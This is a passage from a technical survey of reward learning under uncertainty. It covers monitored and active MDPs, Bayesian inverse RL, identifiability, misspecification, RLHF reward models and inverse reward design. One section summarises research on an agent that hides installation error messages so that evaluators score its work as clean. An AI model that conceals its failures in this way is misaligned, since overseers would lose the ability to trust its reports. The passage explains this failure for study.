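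| Plan | Value if $p=0$ | Value if $p=1$ | True expectation | Value under averaged dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Carry by hand | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average of $p$ is one half. A robot that plans with this average calculates that the trolley will clear both thresholds with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, so it carries the plate by hand. This is the wrong choice because the trolley clears either both thresholds or neither, each with probability one half. The trolley's true value is the mean of $p^2$, which exceeds the square of the mean by the variance of $p$, which is $\tfrac14$.

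The same thing happens in the general formula. Expanding the inverse matrix in $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$ gives

$$V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi R + \gamma^2 (T^\pi)^2 R + \cdots$$

Each term contains $R$ only once, but the transition matrix appears in higher and higher powers, and averaging a matrix before raising it to a power usually gives a different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose instead that the trolley is sure to get through but the rewards are unknown, and they are equally likely to be 0 at both thresholds or 0.5 at both. The rewards are perfectly correlated, but the expected total is 0.5 whether the robot averages them before or after adding.

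Each of the robot's candidate worlds is deterministic, but in the averaged one the outcome at every threshold is a coin toss, which the robot knows to be false. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, note that averaging the dynamics in this way mixes what the agent doesn't know with what is really random. They also give conditions under which the averaged dynamics still yield the correct expected value for a fixed policy: the unknown transition probabilities at different states are independent, and no state recurs within a run. If the two thresholds had independent values of $p$, the true expectation for the trolley would indeed be 0.25, and carrying the plate would be right.

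Luis and colleagues think the ban on recurring states is no real restriction, because adding a clock to the state makes the same place at two times count as two states. This removes the recurrence but violates the independence assumption, because a robot that crosses the same threshold twice faces the same unknown $p$ both times.

If $\phi$ and $\theta$ are both unknown but independent, an agent without further evidence can still average the rewards, though it must consider each candidate dynamics separately. If a single parameter determines both the rewards and the dynamics, as *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* allows, even using the mean reward can give the wrong value. For example, suppose an action succeeds only when the parameter is 1, but success earns a reward of 1 only when the parameter is 0. The action never earns a reward, but if the two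 parameter values are equally likely, averaging success and reward separately gives it an estimated value of 0.25.

### Rewards that the agent can see

A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state and several actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown mean. There are no dynamics to learn, so only the reward is unknown, yet bandits are a standard problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner sees a sample of the reward on every pull, the reward model supplies the likelihood of that sample, and pulling an arm gives evidence against a wrong estimate of its mean. Of the four differences, only linearity remains, because the other three depended on the agent not seeing the reward.

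In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward at a fixed query cost $c$. Rewards it doesn't observe still count towards its total. Schulze and Evans give the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good, and someone has to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money. An ordinary bandit problem doesn't include the price of evaluations.

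Losing $c$ for each reward it observes makes the agent's problem harder. Krueger and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm and never querying. In an ordinary bandit with $n$ rounds, worst-case regret grows like $n^{1/2}$, but when each query loses $c$, it grows like $n^{2/3}$. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 versus 460. Telling two nearly equal arms apart takes many samples. In the ordinary bandit, each sample from the worse arm loses only the small gap between them, but an active learner loses $c$ on every query, however small the gap.

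In a bandit, the best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop permanently. Once the agent declines to observe a reward, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use it, so observing becomes less worthwhile. In an MDP, which rewards are worth observing also depends on the layout. Schulze and Evans describe a corridor that offers a single action in each state until a fork at the end. The agent will collect the corridor's rewards whatever it does, so observing is worth the penalty only at the fork. If the fork comes at the start, every later reward is relevant to which branch to take, and the agent should observe all of them.

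The usual exploration methods do badly here. Optimistic methods add a bonus to uncertain rewards and then plan as though the result were the true reward, so the agent has no reason to look. Posterior sampling fails in the same way, as it did in the kitchen. A learner that only compares the returns from looking and not looking finds that, for the same action, looking always reduces the return by $c$, so it learns never to look.

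Schulze and Evans reduce the problem to a Bayes-adaptive MDP by adding a null reward $\bot$ for steps on which the agent doesn't query the reward, and leaving the belief about rewards unchanged on those steps. An existing planner that simulates possible futures then finds the optimal policy in the limit of unlimited simulation. In practice, the agent queried far too rarely. The simulated futures made little use of what a query would reveal, so queries looked worthless and the agent didn't make any. It therefore had no reward data with which to improve the simulations. Letting the simulated agent learn from its simulated queries helped considerably.

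### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty. The model adds a *monitor*, a second process that has its own states, actions and rewards and determines what the agent sees of the original reward. For a household robot, the monitor might be the owner, who is sometimes out, together with sensors that cover only some rooms. The robot still earns the reward for what it does in an empty house. If it spills water and the floor dries before the owner returns, nobody will ever complain, but the spill was as bad as if the owner had seen it.

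An agent makes mistakes if it treats a missing reward as zero. In another version of the plant-watering task, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot request monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. A robot that learned a model of the rewards soon stopped requesting monitoring and watered the plants well without it. A robot that read $\bot$ as 0 kept requesting monitoring indefinitely, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ with monitoring and nothing without it.

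An agent may also have to do something else before it can see a reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a small coin lies nearer to the agent than a large one, and the agent sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, takes the nearer one, and never learns that the large one is worth more. To find the best policy, it has to press the button first, although pressing it earns nothing.

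An agent may never be able to observe some rewards, whatever it does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) collect all the reward functions the agent cannot tell apart and have it plan for the worst of them. In their illustration, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. After enough attempts, it assumes a snake and goes up. A Bayesian agent would instead weigh the two possibilities by its prior and might go left.

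Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a looser test, under which a problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot rule out. The looser test fits the corridor example better, because an invisible reward that the agent collects on every path doesn't affect what it should do. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem hopeless if any policy might be optimal, and give the example of an agent that never sees a reward.

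Even in an unsolvable problem, an agent can sometimes guess correctly by treating similar situations alike. When the right half of the room contained only ordinary plants, the watering robot handled them correctly without ever seeing a reward there. But its data were also consistent with a household that wanted those plants kept dry. The guess was correct because the experimenters had given both halves the same rewards. When the room contained cacti, the same kind of guess was wrong.

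To make the robot cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and optimised for the worst one in each sample of ten. The original robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode on average. The cautious robot gave that type about a fifth as much water, and gave familiar plants in the unmonitored half slightly more than before. The method relies on the models making different predictions about unfamiliar things. If they all make the same wrong prediction, optimising for the worst one doesn't reveal the error.

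### Rewards that only a person sees

The kitchen robot, the patient-trial designer and the household robot all have to act to earn rewards they may not see, and may have to give up some reward in order to learn. In active and monitored settings, however, the agent does not have to interpret feedback, because any feedback it gets is the reward itself, already on the right scale. Parisi and colleagues' definition does allow a monitor that distorts the reward, and the agent would then need an observation model for the displayed numbers. But Kazemipour and colleagues and Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing.

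An agent that chose not to look learns nothing from seeing $\bot$. But when an owner speaks up only if something is wrong, their silence is informative, and the robot can use that information only if it knows the owner behaves this way.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) let only the person see the rewards. In each round the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person observes the reward. The robot sees only the requests. If the person already knows what they want and only occasionally asks for the wrong arm, the robot can pull the arm requested most often and will make only finitely many mistakes on average. This is better than any learner can do in an ordinary bandit, because the person has already done the learning.

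The same robot can keep choosing the worse arm forever if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose the person knows the average reward of one arm and has had bad luck with the other. If they always ask for the arm that has looked best so far, they will now ask for the first arm, and the robot will choose it. Neither will try the second arm again, even if it is better.

A person who asks for the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0 does poorly alone, because they spend a fixed share of their time on inferior arms. But a robot that knows this rule can infer every reward from the person's next request, and Chan and colleagues show that the pair can do as well as the best possible learner in an ordinary bandit.

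## Reading human behaviour as noisy evidence of reward

The robot in the assistive bandit could recover the rewards because it knew the rule by which the person chose. Designers seldom know such a rule, and most of them fall back on *noisily rational* choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. Under this model a person tends to pick better options but sometimes picks a worse one. If the person chooses from a set of options $C$ and $\theta$ is the true reward parameter, the probability of choosing $c$ is

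$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta=0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows their mistakes disappear. The formula is an observation model in the sense used above, so the agent can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about $\theta$ after each choice.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a person helps themselves to dish A or dish B. The dish they want is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0, and the robot starts with even odds. With $\beta=1$ the person takes the right dish with probability $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$. If they take A, the odds on $\theta=A$ are multiplied by $e$, and the robot's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Three independent choices of A multiply the odds by $e^3\approx20$, which gives 0.95. (The 80% reliable replies in the kitchen fit the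 same formula with $\beta\approx0.69$, because the two dishes there differed by 2.)

If the robot instead wrongly assumes $\beta=5$, one choice multiplies its odds by $e^5\approx148$ and immediately brings its belief to 0.993, even when that choice was a slip. The robot expects about one slip in 150 choices, but the person makes 27 in 100. More evidence helps only slowly. After three choices, the robot is at least 99.3% sure of whichever dish the person chose more often, but that dish is the wrong one 18% of the time. Because the robot is so sure, it also has almost no reason to ask which dish the person prefers.

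*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose the robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by $\epsilon$ on average. Among all the distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means that it adds the least further information. Each $\epsilon$ corresponds to one $\beta$. In the two-dish example, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives $\beta=1$ and one of 0.007 gives $\beta=5$. The derivation justifies using the formula when the robot knows only the average shortfall, but it gives no reason to think that human mistakes actually follow this distribution.

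### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A dish is a single choice. Someone who walks through a building or drives a car makes many choices, most of which matter for where they lead. Ramachandran and Amir handle this by replacing the reward of an option with its optimal action value. Write $Q^*(s,a,R)$ for the total discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after, if the reward function is $R$. Then

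$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a,R))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a',R))}.$$

The learner sees a list of states and the actions the person took in them. It also needs the transition probabilities to work out $Q^*$.

The method begins with a prior over reward functions. When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the reward of each state as independent and uniform within some range. If most states probably carry no reward, a distribution that peaks at zero is better. For adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked makes little difference once someone has taken the treasure.

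The learner then computes the likelihood of each candidate $R$ by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions under that $R$. This assumes that the person follows one fixed policy and is trying to collect reward, not to explore. The assumption fails when the person is still finding out what they like, as in the assistive bandit. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

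A single best guess at the reward would often mislead. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which a person keeps returning to one state, which leads at random back to itself or to one of two others. The person may like that state, or may put up with it for a chance of reaching either of the others. All three explanations fit the behaviour, and the posterior has a peak for each.

There are too many reward functions to list, so the learner samples them. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, works like this:

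1. Pick a reward function at random from a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random, which changes the reward function slightly.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes a few steps because little has changed.
4. Move to the new reward function for certain if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old.
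5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the reward functions visited as samples.

The ratio in step 4 spares the learner from computing the constant in Bayes' rule. The denominator of the *likelihood* does not cancel in the same way, because it depends on $R$, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats it as a constant too. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, and we add 1 to every reward. Every action value rises by 10, and the new reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour as the old one. Without the denominator, though, each observation would count about 22,000 times more heavily in favour of the new one. Keeping the denominator adds little computation, because the algorithm already computes the action values it needs.

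In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir tested two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning a little short of the optimum and one that looked ahead slightly fewer steps than the task's full horizon. Their method came closer to the true rewards than the earlier algorithm of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and the policies computed from its estimates lost less reward. They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the sampler converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states $N$, provided no reward exceeds something of order $1/N$. This condition matters, although they call it harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. The likelihood depends on $\beta$ times the reward, so shrinking every reward while keeping $\beta$ fixed amounts to assuming a less reliable expert. Under this condition, even $N$ observations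 can shift the odds between two candidate rewards only by a bounded factor, so the proof covers only weak evidence, for which sampling is easy anyway.

### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People also reveal what they want in ways other than demonstrating a task, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues fit all of these behaviours into the noisily rational model by specifying, for each kind, which options the person chose from and what robot behaviour each option stands for. They call the link from options to robot behaviour a *grounding*. The model needs it because a reward function scores the robot's trajectory (what it does over time) and can't score a person's push or words.

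| Behaviour | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction by pushing | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Off, or doing nothing | Staying put for the rest of the time, or carrying on |
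| Spoken instruction | Every instruction they might have given | An average over all trajectories that fit the words |
| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The same formula then covers every row. Someone who switches the robot off could have done nothing, so the robot learns that staying put was probably better than what it was about to do. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with never moving again, but a person who wanted that would more likely have said "stay still". The robot can infer this only by considering what else the person might have said. Even a tidy room can count as a choice. If nobody has trodden on a carpet on the shortest route, people have probably been walking round it.

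The option set also limits what a piece of evidence can reveal. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. This rules out every reward function that favours the rug but reveals nothing about the goal, since both routes reach it. A demonstration reveals more, because the person could also have shown a route that never reached the goal.

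To combine several kinds of evidence, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, assuming as before that the errors are independent. It can also choose which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this choice in eight simulated grid worlds, with 50 different true reward functions and ten questions each. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates fastest at first, and comparisons were then better for making the remaining fine distinctions. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment gives little evidence about how noise would change this order. When a person can give several kinds of feedback, their choice of kind is also evidence. For example, someone who hits the off switch when they could have gently pushed the robot probably thought a push would not be enough.

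Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person's options are left implicit, the robot may be wrong about what they were. In the two-dish example, suppose dish B had run out before the person reached the table. Taking A is then no evidence of preference, but a robot that thinks both dishes were there assigns a probability of 0.73 to the person preferring A. After three such evenings, the probability rises to 0.95.

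### What unlimited evidence leaves open

More observations sharpen the learner's belief, but they don't always narrow it to one reward function. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of evidence if an unlimited supply of that evidence would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group reward functions that would generate exactly the same data. However much data the learner gets, it can find the group that contains the true reward function but can't tell which function in that group is the true one.

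Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that watching even a flawless expert cannot rule out that the expert cares about nothing, because every behaviour is optimal when all rewards are zero. Watching the expert also cannot reveal the scale of the rewards, which has no effect on which actions are best.

*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and define

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

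Along any run, what the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving, and the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Nothing the agent does can affect that amount. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and let $\Phi$ be 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. One person has no feelings about the kitchen. Another gets 4.5 for entering it, loses 0.5 for each step spent there and loses 5 on leaving. If the second person walks in and straight out again, the total is $4.5-0.9\times5=0$. If they walk in and stay forever it is $4.5-0.5\times9=0$. The two will make the same choices in every building. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case, with the same $\Phi$ in every state, as long as the task never ends. (In a task that can end, a bonus for every step is a reason to dawdle.)

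Skalse and colleagues work out what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward. In the table, the noisy evidence comes from a Boltzmann-rational person whose $\beta$ the learner knows.

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including rescaling |
| Noisy actions in every state | Shaping, and shifts of reward between chance outcomes that keep the average |
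| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | At least rescaling and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

A person's mistakes help the learner infer how much they prefer one option to another. Someone who never errs takes the better of two dishes whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 10. Someone who errs according to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$ takes it 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. This works only if mistakes follow that formula and the learner knows $\beta$, since doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives exactly the same choice probabilities.

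The clips do so well in the table because a clip can end in the kitchen, before the person has given back the 4.5. Here too the result depends on the model of the person, which assumes that they score only what happens in the clip and ignore how well placed the robot is when it ends. I doubt that people score clips that way.

The remaining ambiguity matters little if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the environment where it collected the data, because the reward functions that fit the data usually have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues note an exception for error-free comparisons, which show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C doesn't reveal whether they would take B for certain over a coin toss between A and C.

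The ambiguity can do harm in a new environment. Suppose an action produces a hot plate or a cold one with equal chance. Someone who values the hot plate at 1 and the cold one at −1 behaves just like someone who values them at 1,000 and −1,000, or both at 0, because the action's expected value is 0 in each case. In a new kitchen where the plate always comes out hot, the same action is worth 1, 1,000 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on an action's outcome, the data leave the expected reward unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

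An unknown scale also matters more to an agent with a belief over candidate reward functions than to an agent with one fixed estimate. The mean reward depends on the candidates' relative scales, as noted earlier, and whether a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth asking depends on how much dinner matters. For a single reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, are right to call the ambiguity about constants and rescaling unproblematic, because it doesn't change the person's preference ordering.

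Watching the same person in several environments can help. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, then making one reward function produce the same behaviour as another requires averaging $\Phi$ over the states an action can lead to. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so a match that holds in one building fails in another with different doors. Observations in two kitchens with different probabilities of a hot plate would likewise distinguish people who value the plate from those who are indifferent to it. Shaping that depends on the actual next state remains undetectable however the transition probabilities change, as in the kitchen example.

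### Wants and mistakes as a joint unknown

All of this took the model of the person as given. The problem is harder if the learner must also find out how the person gets from wants to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how much harder. They call this link a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner observes the policy and must split it into a planner and a reward function.

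Any policy is compatible with every reward function, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward. Suppose a person always takes dish A. They may want A and choose well, want B and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and take A by reflex. Even a learner that knows the policy perfectly has no evidence favouring one of these explanations over the others. It also has no safe action to fall back on, because whatever it does, some reward function in the allowed range makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

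The two-dish example shows the same thing. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of people, with $\beta=1$ and with $\beta=-1$. The second kind tends to choose the worse option, and the robot thinks both kinds equally likely whatever $\theta$ is. If the person takes A a thousand times, the robot's belief that they want A is still 0.5. If it begins 90% sure that people choose well, its belief that the person wants A rises towards 0.9 but no further. In both cases, its belief about whether people choose well stays where it started.

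Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A few extra characters turn a program for a sensible pair into one for the pair with both signs reversed, which produces the same behaviour. The absurd accounts are also among the shortest of all. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward. Its program needs hardly more than a description of the policy.

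They also argue that the sensible account is long, because it has to include facts about human bias that the behaviour doesn't settle. For instance, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to quantify the extent to which each shift is an error. This argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The sign-reversal argument is a proof, assuming a programming language in which reversing signs takes little code, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the sensible account.

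Observing a person in varied environments doesn't solve this problem, since someone could want the opposite of what they choose in every one of them. The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. No observation could supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. Asking the person doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because what people say is behaviour too. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" counts as evidence of a mistake only if the learner assumes that regret is usually sincere.

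The theorem seems less alarming to me than it first looks, because weak assumptions are enough to rule out the worst cases. Assuming $\beta>0$ excludes a person who systematically wants the opposite of what they choose. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, let the learner infer specific failings, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. This works only if the family of failings the learner considers includes the person's real ones.

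### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner that uses them draws faulty conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends the analysis to slightly altered behaviour and to wrong parameters within a model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no model of behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

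The effect of a wrong assumption about the person depends on the error, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, the person again has $\beta=1$ and the robot assumes $\beta=5$, but the robot now estimates how much the person prefers A instead of choosing between two fixed candidates. With unlimited data, it sees the person choose A 73% of the time and concludes that A is better by 0.2, when the true difference is 1. It has shrunk every reward by the same factor, so its ranking is right. The error matters only when the robot compares the dinner rewards with a quantity it already knows. If cooking A instead of B carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot wrongly serves B.

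An error about patience does more damage. Someone values a slice of cake at three biscuits but discounts by half for each step of waiting. Offered a biscuit now or cake in two steps, they take the biscuit, because cake two steps away is worth only 0.75 biscuits to them. A learner that assumes the person makes no mistakes and has a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that $0.81v<1$, so cake is worth less than 1.23 biscuits. Later, when it can hand over either cake or two biscuits immediately, it brings the biscuits, though the person wanted the cake. Random slips would have averaged out, but this person makes the same choice every day, and each repetition appears to confirm the error.

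People can also misjudge a machine's work when they reason correctly but don't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. The evaluator reads only the log, and a log with no errors might mean that all went well or that the agent hid the errors. The paper represents the evaluator by a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what they saw.

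For example, suppose a clean installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and the evaluator assigns a 20% chance to hidden errors when no error appears in the log. The evaluator will score every such log at $0.8-0.2=0.6$ and a failure with visible errors at −1. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will conclude that hiding errors raises the reward from −1 to 0.6, and an agent trained on that reward will hide them. A learner that knows about the 20% can correctly read the 0.6 as an average over two cases, but it can't work out the two values from the average alone. It also needs other evidence, such as the score for a visible failure and the premise that hiding a failure doesn't improve it.

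### Inferring what a language model was trained for

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons are usually described by the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula for noisily rational choice between two options.

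In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's own answers as demonstrations and infer a posterior over the objective behind them. To have a known reward to compare with the inferred one, they trained "expert" versions of small models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt from a public collection, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens from the expert and one from the original version, and treated the expert's as the preferred text. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of numerical features that the language model computes from a text. The prior over the weights is a normal distribution centred on zero, and they approximate the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

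(In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the option set here is a fiction. The expert never saw the other continuation. It produced its own out of everything it could have written.)

The inferred reward scored the expert's text higher in 75% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) and in 77% with an eight-billion-parameter model. It was better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones, ranking pairs with one of each correctly 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger. On a separate helpfulness task, pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both models.

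Bou and colleagues also split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. A language model trained on the reward from the first round alone learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. This is good evidence that the later rewards were usable, and that the flaws in a poorly determined reward can stay hidden until a model is trained to maximise it.

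I am less convinced by their measure of remaining ambiguity, the logarithm of the posterior's volume. They report −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the sequence of five, with almost the same pairwise accuracy (76% and 75%). Splitting the data cannot by itself remove ambiguity, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. The difference must therefore come from different amounts of data or from the approximate fitting. The logarithm is also a sum over all the weights. With two thousand weights, for example, a drop of 701 means that each bell curve became about 16% narrower. A narrow posterior is also not necessarily correct, as the robot with $\beta=5$ showed.

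The most practical result from Bou and colleagues comes from a test for shortcuts, in which they inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and compared how well different signals identified the affected texts. Given a random pair of one marked and one clean text, the toxicity classifier ranked them correctly 55 to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. The average inferred reward was correct 63 to 70% of the time, and the variance of the reward under the posterior 86 to 88%, so the spread of the belief carried information that was missing from its mean. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. That is less surprising, because when the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance is a weighted sum of their squares, which is already a kind of distance.

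The experiments used known objectives and fairly small models, and the inferred reward was a simple function of fixed features. It is not yet known whether the method would recover the objective of a model whose training was undocumented.

Other work uses a single estimate of the reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward from demonstrations using eight features that a person can inspect, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and the length of the answer. The reward is high for answers that look more like the demonstrations than like the model's own output, and they refit it as the model changes. A model first trained to copy 4,000 demonstrations and then trained on this reward beat the original model in 86% of the comparisons that were not ties, against 79% for copying alone. Without a posterior, the method gives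 no warning when the eight features leave out something that matters. Refitting partly compensates, since it can remove a reward that the model has begun to exploit, provided that the exploit shows up in the features.

Standard reward models also give a single number for each answer. To add uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a model should report upper and lower bounds along with its estimate, and the bounds should be calibrated so that their actual error rate matches the stated one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists two practical ways to estimate uncertainty. A developer can train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, or keep one model and apply Bayes' rule only to its last layer, which takes much less compute. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden variable and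 infers a posterior from a few demonstrations supplied at the time of use. Once a model has a posterior, developers mostly use it for caution. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward during training, which discourages drift in the language model towards answers whose reward is uncertain.

These methods measure uncertainty from having too little data, not the chance that the formula for human choice is wrong, and several reward models that all rest on the Bradley–Terry formula will share its errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also points out that information is lost earlier, because standard training records only which answer won. An answer preferred by 51 to 49 gets the same label as one preferred by 99 to 1, although under noisily rational choice with $\beta=1$ those proportions correspond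 to reward gaps of 0.04 and 4.6. The paper recommends keeping the proportions as labels and scoring the reward model on how well it predicts them.

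## Inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually tries it out in a few places and adjusts the numbers until the robot behaves well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the finished function as evidence about what the designer wants, which the robot should interpret in light of where the designer tested the function.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes her reward function for those. The robot later meets lava, which Alice would have penalised heavily if she had thought of it. A robot that takes her function literally drives into the lava.

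A robot that knows Alice tested her function only on maps without lava can reason differently. On those maps, adding a lava penalty wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, so Alice had no reason to include one or leave it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In both cases, the inference depends on what else the person could have said or written, and what difference it would have made.

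### The reward design problem and its inverse

The formal version starts from a *reward design problem*, which Singh and colleagues formulated in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true reward function $r^*$;
- a world model $\tilde M$, which is an MDP without its reward function;
- a set of proxy reward functions that the designer can choose from;
- an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory if it receives a given proxy in that world.

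The designer tries to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour earns the most true reward. Singh and colleagues studied robots of limited ability, which can do better with a well-chosen proxy than with the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited and picks a good proxy, but not always the best one.

In the *inverse* problem, the robot knows the world model, the available proxies, the agent model and the proxy the designer picked. It also has a set of candidate true reward functions and must infer which of them is $r^*$.

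Suppose that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(\xi)=\theta\cdot f(\xi)$. The vector $f(\xi)$ might count the steps on dirt, grass and lava, and the reward parameter $\theta$ then holds a weight for each. The observation model is noisily rational choice again, except that the person is now choosing a reward function:

$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde f)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot f_{\theta'})\,d\theta'.$$

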